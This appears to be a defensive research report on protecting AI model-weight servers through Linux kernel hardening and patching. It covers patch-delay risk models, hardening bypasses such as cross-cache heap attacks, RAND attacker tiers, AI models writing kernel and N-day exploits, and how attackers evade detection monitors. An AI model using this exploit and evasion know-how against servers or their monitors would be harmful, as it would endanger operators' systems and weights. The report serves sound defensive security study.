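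Bad Epoll is one such flaw, and a team from Seoul National University earned $92,337 for it. Two parts of the kernel had to collide within a window of about six machine instructions, which should almost never happen. The team found a way to widen the window and to retry safely after a miss, and the exploit worked 99% of the time. A developer reading the bug report might have dismissed the flaw as too hard to exploit.

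Only about ten of the 130 flaws might also give root on Android, largely because many of the rest are in optional features that Android doesn't use. This fits Kroah-Hartman's estimate that most kernel flaws are in code that a given machine doesn't need. A general-purpose Linux server usually keeps many of these optional features available.

Confirmed attacks are much rarer. The Wisconsin tracker marks only Copy Fail and Bad Epoll as exploited. *Organizations Warned of 3 Exploited Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that CISA added three kernel flaws to the US government's catalogue of exploited flaws in September. These flaws let attackers crash a machine, or read or change its memory. The catalogue misses attacks that nobody noticed, so its count is a minimum.

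### How patch delay affects the risk

A simple model shows why the time it takes to install fixes matters so much. Suppose that usable public exploits appear at random, at an average rate of *r* per year, and that each one works on a given server for a time *d* before the operator installs the fix. On average, *rd* exploits work at any one moment. If the exploits appear independently of each other, the number that work follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that none of them works is exp(−*rd*). The chance that at least one works is therefore:

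1 − exp(−*rd*)

With ten exploits a year and a 14-day delay, *rd* is 10 × 14/365, or 0.38, and the chance is about 32%. The table gives the chance for three rates. Igor Seletskiy, head of the Linux vendor CloudLinux, told Vaughan-Nichols that one or two root flaws affecting several distributions used to appear in a typical year. Ten a year is close to what happened in 2026. Forty a year is roughly the pace of kernelCTF exploits, and would apply only if all of them became public and worked on the operator's kernel.

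| Usable public exploits per year | Fixed after 2 days | Fixed after 14 days | Fixed after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 7% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 32% | 81% |
| 40 | 20% | 78% | Over 99% |

These figures are illustrative. The actual delay varies, and exploits do not appear independently. They came in clusters in 2026, because one discovery led researchers to examine the surrounding code. For the same yearly total, clustering leaves more days with no working exploit, but also some days with several. The model also treats every flaw as usable on the server, which overstates the risk for an operator who has removed unneeded modules. The delay should be counted until the server restarts with the new kernel, because installing an update on disk does not change the kernel already running in memory.

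The formula gives the chance for an attacker who arrives on a random day and tries at once. An attacker who can stay on the machine unnoticed for a time *T* has a higher chance, 1 − exp(−*r*(*d* + *T*)), because they can use any exploit that already works on arrival or appears during the stay. With ten exploits a year and a stay of 30 days, the chance is 58% even if the operator installs every fix within two days, and 70% if it takes 14 days. Fast updates therefore help much less against an intruder who can wait, provided the intruder uses an exploit before its fix is installed.

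Patching within two days may also be impossible. The kernel project had fixed CVE-2026-98432 before Anthropic described its exploit on 27 October, but two days later neither Ubuntu nor Red Hat had released a fixed kernel. In November, The Hacker News' *Red Hat Patches 9.8-Rated Linux TCP RCE Flaw While Ubuntu Releases Fixes* (2026) reported that Red Hat had patched the flaw while Ubuntu was still testing its fixes. Ubuntu's database entry, *CVE-2026-98432*, shows fixes for the four newest releases by 10 November, 26 days after the CVE appeared. Ubuntu was still working on fixes for the 2016, 2018 and 2020 releases.

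After the vendor releases a fix, the operator still has to restart the server, after first stopping the model or moving its work elsewhere. Seletskiy expected that companies might have to do this every week for months.

The model leaves out zero-days. Copy Fail was exploitable for almost nine years, and nobody knows whether someone secretly used it before 2026. Even a properly reported flaw may stay unfixed for a long time. The Seoul team reported Bad Epoll on 17 February 2026. The developers' first fix did not fully work, and the final one reached the main kernel source on 24 April, 66 days after the report, so installing updates faster would not have helped anyone during that time.

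### Whether the old flaws are running out

AI tools might eventually make the kernel safer by finding most of its old flaws. A given piece of code has a finite number of flaws, and each correct fix removes one.

The strongest sign of this is that people keep reporting the same flaws. Linux Pro Magazine's *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List* quotes Linux creator Linus Torvalds complaining of "enormous duplication" as different people found the same things with the same tools. Christopher Robinson of OpenSSF told Vaughan-Nichols that about 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates.

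Ecologists use such repeats to estimate the size of an animal population. If they keep catching animals they have already tagged, they have probably caught a good share of the population. If every kernel flaw were equally likely to turn up in each report, 30% duplicates would mean that researchers had already found about half of the flaws. That assumption is plainly too generous, because people who use the same tools find the same easy flaws, and the duplicates don't show how many flaws those tools miss.

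A single change to epoll in 2023 introduced two race conditions. Anthropic's Mythos model found one but missed the other, Bad Epoll, which human researchers found later. The Seoul team suspects that Bad Epoll was hard to spot because its timing window is very short. A standard tool for detecting kernel memory errors does not readily catch it either.

Researchers were also still finding old flaws late in the year. NFS2ROOT, reported at the end of November, had been in Linux for about 12 years. The number of CVEs per release was still rising at the last count, so researchers were probably not close to running out of flaws to find. The tools have improved quickly too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. A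 better model can find flaws in code that an earlier one has already searched.

Flaws still have to be reviewed and fixed after they are found. By October 2026, Anthropic's models had reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws across many open-source projects, including Linux, and its staff had been able to review only about 6,000. The kernel's maintainers have a similar problem. TechSpot reports that they used to get two or three security reports a week and now get five to ten a day. Attackers, who need only one working flaw, can use similar tools.

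Attackers can also use each fix to find the flaw it repairs. In May, Torvalds described a case in which someone published an explanation of a flaw within three hours of the fix. An operator who is slow to update may therefore be in more danger while researchers work through the old flaws than before the search began.

Developers also keep adding new flaws. Of the nine that Alsawaf singled out, six entered Linux in version 6.0 (late 2022) or later, including one in version 6.14 (2025).

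## What kernel hardening blocks and what gets past it

Exploits for kernel flaws often appear before the fixes do, so operators also rely on hardening, which means settings and built-in defences that make flaws harder to reach or exploit. In *SoK*, a survey of Linux hardening, Hu, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared 121 exploits published since 2015 with 51 defences. They rated 20 of the defences relatively secure and 31 bypassable or obsolete. They also broke the exploits down into 64 kinds of step and found that none of the defences addressed 23 of them.

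Those totals combine four kinds of defence: removing code an attacker could reach, making exploits unreliable, blocking techniques that many exploits share, and ruling out a whole class of flaw.

### Removing reachable code

An attacker can't exploit a flaw in code that never runs. Operators can stop Linux from loading unneeded modules and use seccomp to block system calls. They can also stop ordinary users from creating user namespaces, which give a process extra capabilities that let it reach a lot of networking code normally reserved for root.

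Google's kernelCTF programme provides the best evidence for this approach. Google (2023) found that 60% of the previous year's entries had used io_uring, a fast interface for file and network operations. Google had also been testing defences against common exploit techniques, and every entry that got past them used an io_uring flaw. It then limited io_uring in its own products, giving up some speed. Entrants also frequently targeted nftables, the kernel's packet filter. The Zer0Con talk *Exploiting a Missed Linux Kernel Patch in a KernelCTF Instance* (2024) counted nearly 40 successful kernelCTF attacks through it.

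The programme's rewards give a rough idea of how much user namespaces help attackers. In one version of the rules, Google offered $21,000 for an exploit against its own server system, but $10,500 if the exploit needed user namespaces or io_uring. On the programme's main target, which has io_uring switched off, an exploit that worked without user namespaces earned an extra $20,000.

Some exploits do not need any of these features. SecurityWeek reports that GhostLock earned $92,337, the same as Bad Epoll. At the rates in those rules, that equals the main target's base reward with every bonus, plus $21,000 for a second target. If those rates still applied, both exploits worked at least 90% of the time without user namespaces, so disabling user namespaces would not have stopped either.

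System-call filters also help only if they block the calls an exploit uses. A post quoted by Schneier on Security warns that Kubernetes's default filter does not block the ones Copy Fail uses, so operators needed a custom filter.

Removing code barely slows the kernel, but it can break programs. For example, browser sandboxes and containers that run without root often need user namespaces. Someone also has to work out which features each server uses, and check again when the software changes.

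### Making exploitation unreliable

Many exploits require the attacker to know where things are in kernel memory, so Linux randomises some of the locations. It loads the kernel's code at a different address at each boot. An attacker who learns one address in that code can usually work out the rest, because the code moves as a block. Linux can also shift the contents of the kernel stack by a random amount at every system call. Quarkslab's exploit still found the shifted record by monitoring memory it shared with the kernel.

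Defences for the heap, where the kernel allocates most of its small objects, are more elaborate. To exploit a use-after-free there, an attacker usually has to fill the freed slot with their own data before the kernel uses it again. The kernel groups slots into caches by size, so in the simplest attack the data only has to be the right size.

One defence, RANDOM_KMALLOC_CACHES, keeps 16 copies of each cache. Calif's *A Race Within A Race* explains that the kernel picks a copy using a random number set at boot and the place in its source code that requests the memory. Two requests from different places share a cache on only about one boot in 16. But if 16 servers hold the same weights and an attacker can try each of them, the chance of a match on at least one is about 64%. A failed attempt may crash the server, though, and alert the operator.

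Attackers can also avoid the guesswork with a cross-cache attack. They free every object on a page of memory, so the kernel takes the page back and gives it to a different cache. In *Slab allocator hardening and cross-cache attacks*, Popov (2025) tested this on Ubuntu Server 24.04, whose kernel used the 16 random copies and SLAB_BUCKETS, which keeps user-supplied data in separate caches. The two defences blocked simple attacks but made Popov's cross-cache attacks "completely stable". Popov suspects that splitting up the caches leaves fewer unrelated objects around the vulnerable one, which gives the attacker more control.

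Popov used a race condition from 2016 in vsock, a type of socket for communication between a virtual machine and its host. According to the security research team PT SWARM, an ordinary user can trigger the race condition without user namespaces. A server that doesn't use vsock could have blocked the module.

### Google's hardened targets

Google runs a separate kernelCTF target to test defences that standard Linux lacks. It updates this target less often than the others, so researchers can attack it through flaws that have been fixed in newer kernels. An exploit must work at least 70% of the time and clearly bypass one of the defences. A success therefore shows that an attacker with a suitable flaw can bypass that defence, but not how often an up-to-date server has such a flaw.

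One version of the target was based on Linux 6.6 and combined the random caches with SLAB_VIRTUAL. This defence gives each cache its own range of virtual addresses and never reuses that range for another cache, which prevents ordinary cross-cache attacks. Popov considers Linux "wide-open" to these attacks without a similar defence.

Quang Le, a researcher at the security company Calif, broke this target through a flaw that had been in Linux since 2005. The flaw let the kernel keep using a network buffer after freeing it. Le's exploit filled the freed memory with another buffer of the same type, requested by the same line of kernel code. Both buffers therefore always came from the same cache, and neither defence stopped the reuse. The exploit escaped from a container and took full control of the machine.

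The defences restricted Le, who could use only certain objects and had to build up control of the kernel in four stages. But the exploit got the networking privileges it needed from a user namespace, and turning off user namespaces would have stopped it as written.

At Zer0Con in 2024, other researchers presented ways around both defences and a third that Google was testing. They used a flaw in nftables that the kernel developers had already fixed in the main kernel source. The fix took more than eight months to reach the stable kernels that most servers run.

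### Blocking common techniques

Older exploits often put code or data in the attacker's own process and made the kernel use it. Modern x86 processors can block this with two features, SMEP and SMAP. SMEP stops the kernel from running code in user memory, and SMAP stops it from reading or writing user memory except where kernel code briefly lifts the restriction.

Attackers responded by chaining together short fragments of the kernel's own code. They put the list of fragments in kernel memory, where SMEP and SMAP don't apply. *RetSpill* (2023) showed that an attacker doesn't need a separate flaw to get the list there. The kernel saves some of a process's data on its own stack during a system call, and the attacker can choose that data. According to the paper, this gets past most kernel protections.

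Control-flow integrity makes it harder to redirect the kernel's execution. The kernel often calls a function through a pointer stored in memory, which an attacker may be able to change. In the version called KCFI, the compiler adds code before each such call to check that the function has the type the caller expects. The attacker can then redirect the call only to another function of the same type.

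The table shows how several defences did in Hu and colleagues' survey. For each defence, it counts only the exploits that used the step that defence is meant to stop.

| Defence | What the exploit was doing | Exploits that could get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Random location of kernel code | Running a chain of code fragments | 33 of 33 |
| Random order of free heap slots | Arranging objects within a heap cache | 66 of 68 |
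| The most effective of five heap defences | Arranging objects within a heap cache | 19 of 68 |
| SMAP | Switching the kernel to a stack the attacker prepared | 31 of 39 |
| KCFI | Redirecting a function call | 4 of 70 |
| Protection for credential records | Overwriting a credential record | 12 of 12 |
| Protection for page tables | Overwriting a page table | 4 of 4 |

The sample makes the older defences look weaker than they are because it leaves out failed attempts. It probably also overstates KCFI's protection, because KCFI only reached the official Linux source in 2022 and many of the exploit writers had no need to avoid it. A writer who needed to avoid it would probably overwrite data instead of redirecting a call, and the last two rows suggest that Linux protects its most important data poorly. Lin and colleagues only needed to change a user ID. A hypervisor can guard some of this data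 from outside the kernel.

A defence also has to be switched on. Hu and colleagues checked ten Linux distributions and found inappropriate settings in four. They identified four effective defences that distributions rarely use.

### Removing a class of flaw

Some defences, such as bounds checks, prevent a type of mistake instead of making it harder to exploit. In a bounds check, the kernel compares a position or length with the size of the memory before using it. If the check fails, the kernel refuses the operation or halts. GPUBreach relied on a copy that lacked this check. If the check had been there, the forged message might still have crashed the driver, but it would not have let the attacker write to kernel memory.

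Linux can also clear memory automatically, so that a program never receives another program's leftover data. According to the help text for the kernel's settings, the slowdown is usually under 1% for clearing memory when it is allocated and 3–5% for clearing it when it is freed. Clearing on free would also erase the decrypted weights that Linux otherwise leaves in freed pages. The slowdown should be smaller on a serving node, because programs send most of their work to the GPU without involving the kernel.

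Rust, a programming language that Linux accepts alongside C, can prevent many memory errors before the code runs. Its compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory and rejects code that could use memory after it has been freed. If the compiler can't prove that an array access is within bounds, Rust checks it while the program runs. Hu and colleagues attribute about 70% of kernel CVEs to memory corruption, so the potential benefit is large, but they left Rust out of their survey because so few real systems used it in the kernel.

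GPU drivers are among the first large drivers that Linux developers are writing in Rust. Nova, for NVIDIA GPUs, entered the official kernel source in 2025 as an early framework, and Tyr, for Arm's Mali GPUs, followed later that year. Neither could replace the NVIDIA driver on an AI server, because CUDA depends on NVIDIA's own modules, which are in C. Until NVIDIA rewrites those modules, which would be a huge job, Rust elsewhere in the kernel won't protect the GPU driver from its own memory errors.

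Rust would probably have prevented the crash that started Quarkslab's attack. Safe Rust makes a programmer handle the case where an object, such as the GPU belonging to a piece of memory, doesn't exist. But to do things like control hardware, drivers also need sections marked "unsafe", where the programmer takes over some of the compiler's safety checks. The first CVE for Rust code in Linux, in December 2025, came from a race condition involving one of these sections.

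### Logic errors

Copy Fail got past almost all of these defences because the attacker did not need to corrupt a pointer or know any kernel address. The kernel ran its own code in the normal order and wrote four bytes to a page that another part of the kernel had passed to it. Randomising addresses didn't help, and the control-flow integrity checks passed because every call was legitimate. The heap defences didn't apply because the page came from the page cache.

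The permission errors in NVIDIA's driver get past these defences in the same way. Rust's compiler would not detect them either, unless the programmer had encoded the permission rules in the program's types.

Blocking a kernel module works regardless of the type of flaw in it. Operators who blocked the module behind Copy Fail stopped the exploit and any variants that needed the same code. They didn't have to understand the flaw, and could have acted years before anyone found it.

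### Drivers that a GPU server needs

A server that runs models can do without most of the modules that a distribution supplies, such as amateur radio protocols and old network file systems, but it needs the GPU driver. Operators can hide the driver from processes that don't use the GPU, but for processes that do, they can only try to filter the commands sent to it.

The same applies to fast networking. Large clusters often use NVIDIA network cards, which need the mlx5 driver, and RDMA, which lets one server read or write another's memory with little CPU work. In a May 2026 message, Sasha Levin, an NVIDIA engineer who helps maintain Linux's long-term kernels, listed causes of recent severe kernel flaws. Levin wrote that a "big chunk" of the flaws in mlx5, RDMA, the graphics subsystem and some other drivers were in code below the points where Linux consults security policies. SELinux and similar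 systems cannot block that code separately.

For the drivers it needs, a GPU server therefore depends on the weaker kinds of hardening and on fast updates.

### Restarts and live patches

Kroah-Hartman advises operators to run the latest kernel everywhere and points to Android, which manages this on billions of phones. A phone can restart overnight without affecting any other phone, but in a typical large training run, thousands of GPUs work in step, so restarting one server can halt the whole job. The operator has to save the model's state, restart the servers and reload everything.

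The training time lost by restarting servers to install kernel fixes may still be small compared with the risk. Suppose a restart takes 30 minutes, including the time to save and reload the model. Weekly restarts then use 0.3% of the training time, or 4,000 GPU-hours per restart on a cluster of 8,000 GPUs. If usable exploits appear ten times a year and a fix is ready whenever one appears, weekly restarts leave each server exposed to each exploit for 3.5 days on average. The chance that at least one public exploit works at a random moment is then about 9%, compared with about 34% for monthly restarts. Restarts are easier on serving clusters, because the operator can move work off a few servers at a time and restart those.

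A live patch avoids the restart. The operator loads a module with a corrected version of the faulty function, and the running kernel redirects calls to it. Levin wrote that live patching "is great when you have one", but that the problem is getting one in time. Someone has to build the patch for the exact kernel in use. On machines with Secure Boot, operators usually have to wait for their Linux vendor to sign it, and Levin says only a minority of vendors supply live patches at all.

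Breno Leitao, an engineer at Meta, said that a large company's fleet commonly runs hundreds of kernel versions, so a single flaw can require hundreds of separate live patches. Meta also deploys live patches slowly, because an error in the patching mechanism could affect many machines. Live patches from Linux vendors generally cover the vendor's own kernel, so an operator can't count on them for NVIDIA's modules.

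Others want a different way to deliver fixes. In *Zack's Kernel News*, Brown (2026) reports Artem Tashkinov's complaint that the kernel's system of point releases breaks down when serious flaws arrive so quickly.

### The proposed kill switch

In May 2026, soon after Copy Fail and Dirty Frag became public, Levin proposed a faster stopgap, the *killswitch* patch (2026). It would let an administrator disable a single kernel function on a running machine by giving the function's name and a return value, usually an error code. Linux would then return that value on every call without running the function. The change would last until the administrator reversed it or restarted the machine, ideally with a fixed kernel.

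Disabling one function can have narrow effects. In Levin's example, disabling a function to block a flaw in the code that receives encrypted IPsec traffic stops IPsec VPN tunnels from working but doesn't affect other networking. Unlike blocking a module, the switch can also disable code built into the main kernel.

Disabling the wrong function can make things worse. One function in the encryption code behind Copy Fail counts the pieces of data in a request. If an administrator forced it to return zero, its caller would reserve too little memory and write past the end, which is more dangerous than many of the flaws the switch is meant for. Levin therefore recommends disabling the highest-level function that leads to the flaw, so that the whole request fails cleanly, but the patch doesn't enforce this. Levin also warns against disabling functions that run very often, such as memory allocators.

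Paul Moore, who maintains Linux's framework for security policies, objected that root could use the switch to undo restrictions on itself, for example by disabling SELinux's checks. Levin replied that the switch already turns itself off under lockdown and could do the same when a security policy such as SELinux's is active. Moore thought this would leave administrators to choose between two protections.

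The lockdown rule would also block the switch on many machines with Secure Boot, because lockdown normally turns on automatically when Secure Boot is on. Levin argues that operators with Secure Boot need the switch because they can't sign their own live patches.

Daniel Borkmann, another kernel developer, suggested marking more functions as safe to disable or adding more points where a security policy can refuse a request. Song Liu doubted that most flaws would need new points. Levin then had a language model check about 70 recent severe CVEs, and it classed about 40% of them as ones that policies using the existing points could block. Levin had already objected that developers would keep having to add points after each big flaw, because researchers would move on to other parts of the kernel.

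Techzine's *Linux kernel kill switch proposal sparks fierce debate* reports that Red Hat backs the switch, while critics fear that companies would use it to delay real fixes. The developers had not agreed on a design by 26 May, when Levin was still discussing the alternatives with Borkmann. There is no clear sign that the kernel project has since accepted the patch.

Even if it does, the switch would be of limited use for a GPU driver. It can disable functions inside modules, so an operator could use it on a rarely needed part of NVIDIA's driver. But many flaws will be in commands that CUDA needs, such as those that allocate or map memory. In those cases, following Levin's advice to disable the highest-level function would block the attack but also stop the model from running.

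## Whether higher attack costs stop a well-resourced intruder

Hardening and fast updates make it more expensive to take over a kernel. This deters attackers who can't afford the higher price, but others will pay it. A bound, by contrast, holds whatever the attacker's budget, as long as its stated assumptions are true.

If a separate network device limits how fast a server can send data, an attacker who spends ten times as much on kernel exploits for the server still can't send the data any faster. This assumes that the attacker can't also take over the device and that the server has no other connection to the outside. The cost of an attack usually falls gradually as tools improve, but a limit like this can fail all at once if one of its assumptions is false.

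The kernel's limits on memory would reliably stop attackers if they could not reach any exploitable flaw in the kernel or its modules. After the exploits of 2026, nobody can reasonably assume that about an ordinary Linux server. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd, who argues that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability", and that finding a bug in it is only a detail. In practice, the kernel's limits make attacks harder but not impossible, so how much they help depends on who is attacking.

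### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* sorts attackers into five categories by the people, time and money they can put into one operation. RAND asked experts from government, the security industry and AI companies how likely each category was to succeed with each method of attack. The table gives the combined estimates for three methods that could lead to control of a kernel.

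| Attackers | People and time | Budget | Chance with a known flaw that has a fix | Chance with individual zero-days | Chance with a large supply of zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | One person for several days | $1,000 | 40–60% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% |
| Lone professionals | One person for several weeks | $10,000 | 60–80% | 20–40% | Up to 20% |
| Criminal groups | Ten people for several months | $1 million | 60–80% | 60–80% | 20–40% |
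| Leading state-backed groups | 100 people for a year | $10 million | Over 80% | Over 80% | 60–80% |
| The most capable states, on a top priority | 1,000 people for years | $1 billion | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |

RAND puts insiders in the same category as criminal groups. Insiders have far less money but start with access that an outsider would have to gain.

Some states can use the law to get a large, steady supply of zero-days, which are flaws that nobody has fixed yet. According to RAND, China requires people who find zero-days to tell the state before they tell the product's maker. An attacker with 50 zero-days is harder to stop than one with two, because they can use some to get past the monitoring software and the extra layers of defence.

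The percentages describe an average technology company with only basic security, not a well-defended GPU cluster. The experts counted an attack as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if more steps remained. They gave their answers by mid-2024, before AI models could write kernel exploits.

RAND pairs each category of attacker with a security level, from SL1 to SL5. A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop criminal groups and insiders. RAND says more cautiously that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. In 2024, it judged that nobody could yet build one.

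The higher levels require independent layers of security: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Kernel settings can't supply these layers by themselves, because they all count as one layer against an attacker with a usable kernel flaw. From SL4 upwards, RAND wants hardware, not just software, to enforce the most critical protections.

The experts mostly agreed about the weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about states, and a large supply of zero-days was one of the methods they disagreed about most. Some thought the measures in SL3 would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever be a serious obstacle to the most capable states. The estimates in the bottom row of the table are roughly the middle of these opinions and don't show how far apart they were.

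Public evidence can't settle the disagreement, because it leaves out successful operations that went undiscovered or undisclosed. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by the best-resourced states had never become public.

### The cost of an exploit per target

In 2024 RAND reported prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single zero-day across all kinds of software. For Linux, the clearest recent public figures are Google's bounties, such as the $92,337 it paid for Bad Epoll. Google pays for flaws so that developers can fix them. A buyer who plans to keep a flaw secret might pay more, because the exploit will stay useful for longer.

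Even the top price of $2.5 million per exploit is small compared with the value of a leading model. It is about 3% of the $78 million that GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. The budget RAND assumes for a leading state-backed group would cover four exploits at that price, and the budget it assumes for a state's top-priority operation would cover 400.

RAND argues that prices like these still overstate what an attack costs a state, because a state can use the same exploit many times. A $500,000 exploit used on 20 targets costs $25,000 per target, plus whatever else each operation requires. Staff, servers and training also serve many operations. RAND estimates that the top cyber nations can each run more than 100 operations a year at the level of a leading state-backed group.

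Each use of an exploit risks exposing it. A victim who notices the attack may identify the flaw and report it, and the exploit then stops working wherever people install the fix. If an exploit costs *C* and each use has a probability *p* of exposing it, the attacker gets 1/*p* uses on average, at a cost of *pC* per use. With a 5% risk, a $500,000 exploit lasts for an average of 20 uses and costs $25,000 per use. With a 50% risk, it lasts for an average of two uses and costs $250,000 per use. Better detection therefore makes attacks more expensive even if defenders don't find the flaw before attackers use it.

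This reply is sound, but exposure often takes years. RAND cites an earlier finding that a zero-day typically stays secret for about five years after an exploit developer finds it. One Chinese group used a flaw called EpMe for at least four years before anyone discovered it. States have also been willing to risk several zero-days on a single operation. Stuxnet used at least four, and so did the spying campaign against iPhones at the security company Kaspersky.

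How widely an intruder can reuse an exploit depends on the software it attacks. A flaw in a common part of the Linux kernel is useful against banks, ministries and telephone companies, so an intelligence agency may already have an exploit for it when the agency becomes interested in AI models. A flaw in NVIDIA's server driver works only on machines with NVIDIA GPUs, so the agency can spread the cost of an exploit over fewer targets.

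The risk of exposure also matters less to an attacker who uses a published flaw, because there is no secret to lose. Until recently the main obstacle was the skilled labour needed to turn such a flaw into a working exploit, but AI models can now do much of that work.

### Kernel exploits written by AI

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, gave a new Anthropic model a list of 100 memory-corruption flaws reported in the Linux kernel in 2024 and 2025. The model picked out 40 that looked exploitable and tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user root access. More than half of the attempts succeeded, without human help after the first instruction. One of the harder exploits, which combined two flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

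That is the price of one successful run. If all 40 attempts had cost $2,000 each and 21 had succeeded, the average would have been about $3,800 per working exploit. The same researchers report that a run that found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $50 but was one of about a thousand runs that together cost nearly $20,000. An attacker also has to get onto the server and move the weights off it.

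Still, either figure is well within the $10,000 that RAND allows a lone professional. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reuses the 2024 categories and budgets. Those budgets now buy more, and a lone professional with access to a model like Mythos Preview could afford two to five exploits for known kernel flaws, though these would work only on unpatched machines.

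Hardening would have stopped some of the exploits. The two that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail need administrative rights over networking, which most hardened machines deny to ordinary users. The researchers say they have other exploits of similar complexity that use unpatched flaws and need no special permissions.

Linux's defences did even better against attacks over a network. Mythos Preview found several flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans of the kernel's code it had not managed to exploit any of them. It did succeed against FreeBSD, whose kernel lacked two of the usual defences: a random load address and, because of its compiler settings, an overflow guard on the vulnerable buffer. Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell* (2026) describes how a Claude model wrote an exploit for the same flaw in about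 four hours of working time, three days after FreeBSD announced it.

Linux's advantage did not last. Anthropic announced its remote exploit for CVE-2026-98432 in October 2026, a little over six months after the Mythos Preview results. One exploit does not make remote takeovers of Linux routine, but an operator who treated the earlier failures as a lasting limit would have been wrong by the autumn, because those failures reflected what one model could do in April.

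Many defences work by making exploitation tedious. Carlini and colleagues expect AI to weaken these more than others, because a model can get through tedious work quickly and cheaply. They have more confidence in hard barriers, among which they include the random placement of the kernel in memory. That confidence seems too high, because Mythos Preview got past this randomisation in several of its own exploits by using an additional flaw. The researchers also found a place where Linux deliberately gives programs a kernel address, which reveals the layout without any memory error. A defence that can be defeated with one more flaw only raises the cost of an attack, and flaws are becoming cheaper to find.

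### How quickly a fix becomes an exploit

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, June 2026) examined how fast a model can turn a fix into an attack. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that some machines still have.

The researchers first used 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser. Mythos Preview wrote eight working exploits, all within about 12 hours, according to The Decoder. Help Net Security's *Mythos Preview can weaponize N-day vulnerabilities in hours* reports that the first was ready within an hour of the fix becoming available, 18 days before the release of the Firefox version containing the fix.

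The second test used 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, a harder target because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. Anthropic reports that the model produced eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the system. According to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*, the first demonstration of a flaw took 31 minutes and the slowest complete exploit took 5.7 hours. The eight exploits cost about $15,700 in total, or roughly $2,000 each.

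Organisations install fixes far more slowly than that. SecurityWeek cites Anthropic's figures for managed Windows computers, which show that an update typically takes seven days to reach 90% of them and that they are not forced to restart until day 11. Anthropic adds that an attacker would still need to do further work to turn an exploit into a real campaign.

Neither test used Linux, but Linux gives an attacker a better start than Windows does, because anyone can read the source code of each fix. An attacker who can write exploits from fixes doesn't have to wait for a researcher to publish an exploit. The patch-delay model is based on public exploits, so it understates the risk from such an attacker. The model's assumption that the danger ends when the operator installs the fix still holds for known flaws, however quickly the attacker can write exploits.

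Restricting access to the strongest models slows this but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic found that its public models could also build exploits, though fewer, when it turned off their safeguards. The Decoder reports two Firefox exploits from Opus 4.8 and one each from two older models. Axios notes that some openly available models were already finding flaws at a level similar to Mythos Preview's. A company's safeguards don't apply to someone who runs another developer's model on their own computers.

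Cheap exploits also weaken the argument about exposure. If a replacement costs $2,000, an attacker can afford to lose an exploit every time they use it. The threat of exposure still deters attackers who depend on rare zero-days, but it has little effect on those who write new exploits for the bugs fixed each week.

### What defenders gain from the same tools

Defenders can use these models too, and they often get access first. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source developers, through Project Glasswing, to let them repair important software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic argues that this could give defenders a durable advantage. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run, after a difficult transition. They compare the models to fuzzers, which people once feared would mostly help attackers but which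 software projects now run constantly to find their own bugs.

According to Forkast, Glasswing participants had used the model to find more than 10,000 serious flaws by May 2026.

Repairing flaws is slower than finding them. By April, maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Anthropic's researchers had found. *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years* quotes Nicholas Carlini, one of those researchers, as saying he had several hundred Linux kernel crashes that the maintainers had not seen because he had not had time to check them. An attacker only has to see whether an exploit works, while a defender has to confirm the flaw, agree on a fix, make sure it breaks nothing else and get it onto every machine.

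Some of the checking may speed up. When security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's reports, they gave 89% of them exactly the same severity rating as the model. Installing kernel fixes is harder to speed up. Forkast describes a flaw in XFS, a Linux file system, that affected more than 16 million systems and had no workaround, so operators had to install a new kernel and restart.

Anthropic (2026) reports flaws privately and gives maintainers time to fix them before publishing the details, but a public fix can still reveal the flaw it repairs.

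A model can also miss serious flaws, as Mythos did with Bad Epoll. In about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, Mythos Preview found nothing worse than a flaw that let an attacker crash the machine. Six months later, Calif's *$ cat bugs.txt* listed a new exploit that gave root on OpenBSD through a 37-year-old kernel bug.

Unlike most operators, a company that develops AI can use its strongest unreleased model to search for flaws in its own servers, with their exact kernel, drivers and settings, before outsiders have a model as good. Fixing the flaws it finds should remove many that an attacker would easily discover. But even a search that finds nothing can't establish that no reachable flaw is left, so the company can't treat the kernel's protection as a firm limit on what an intruder can do.

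### Whether extra steps lead to detection

Hardening can also help the defender detect an attack, whatever the exploits cost, because it often forces the attacker to take more steps. If the defender notices each step with probability *q*, independently of the others, an attack with *k* steps goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *q*)<sup>*k*</sup>. With *q* at 0.2, a five-step attack goes unnoticed 33% of the time and an eight-step attack 17% of the time. The three extra steps roughly halve the attacker's chance of staying hidden, even if none of them would have stopped the attack.

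In a real attack, the chances of detecting each step are correlated, because the same monitoring software usually watches for all of them. An attacker can buy that software, test the whole attack against it in advance and change whatever sets off an alarm. Suppose the software detects each step with probability 0.4 for half of all attackers and detects nothing the other half do. The average is still 0.2 per step, but a five-step attack goes undetected 54% of the time and an eight-step attack 51% of the time, so the three extra steps barely raise the chance of detection.

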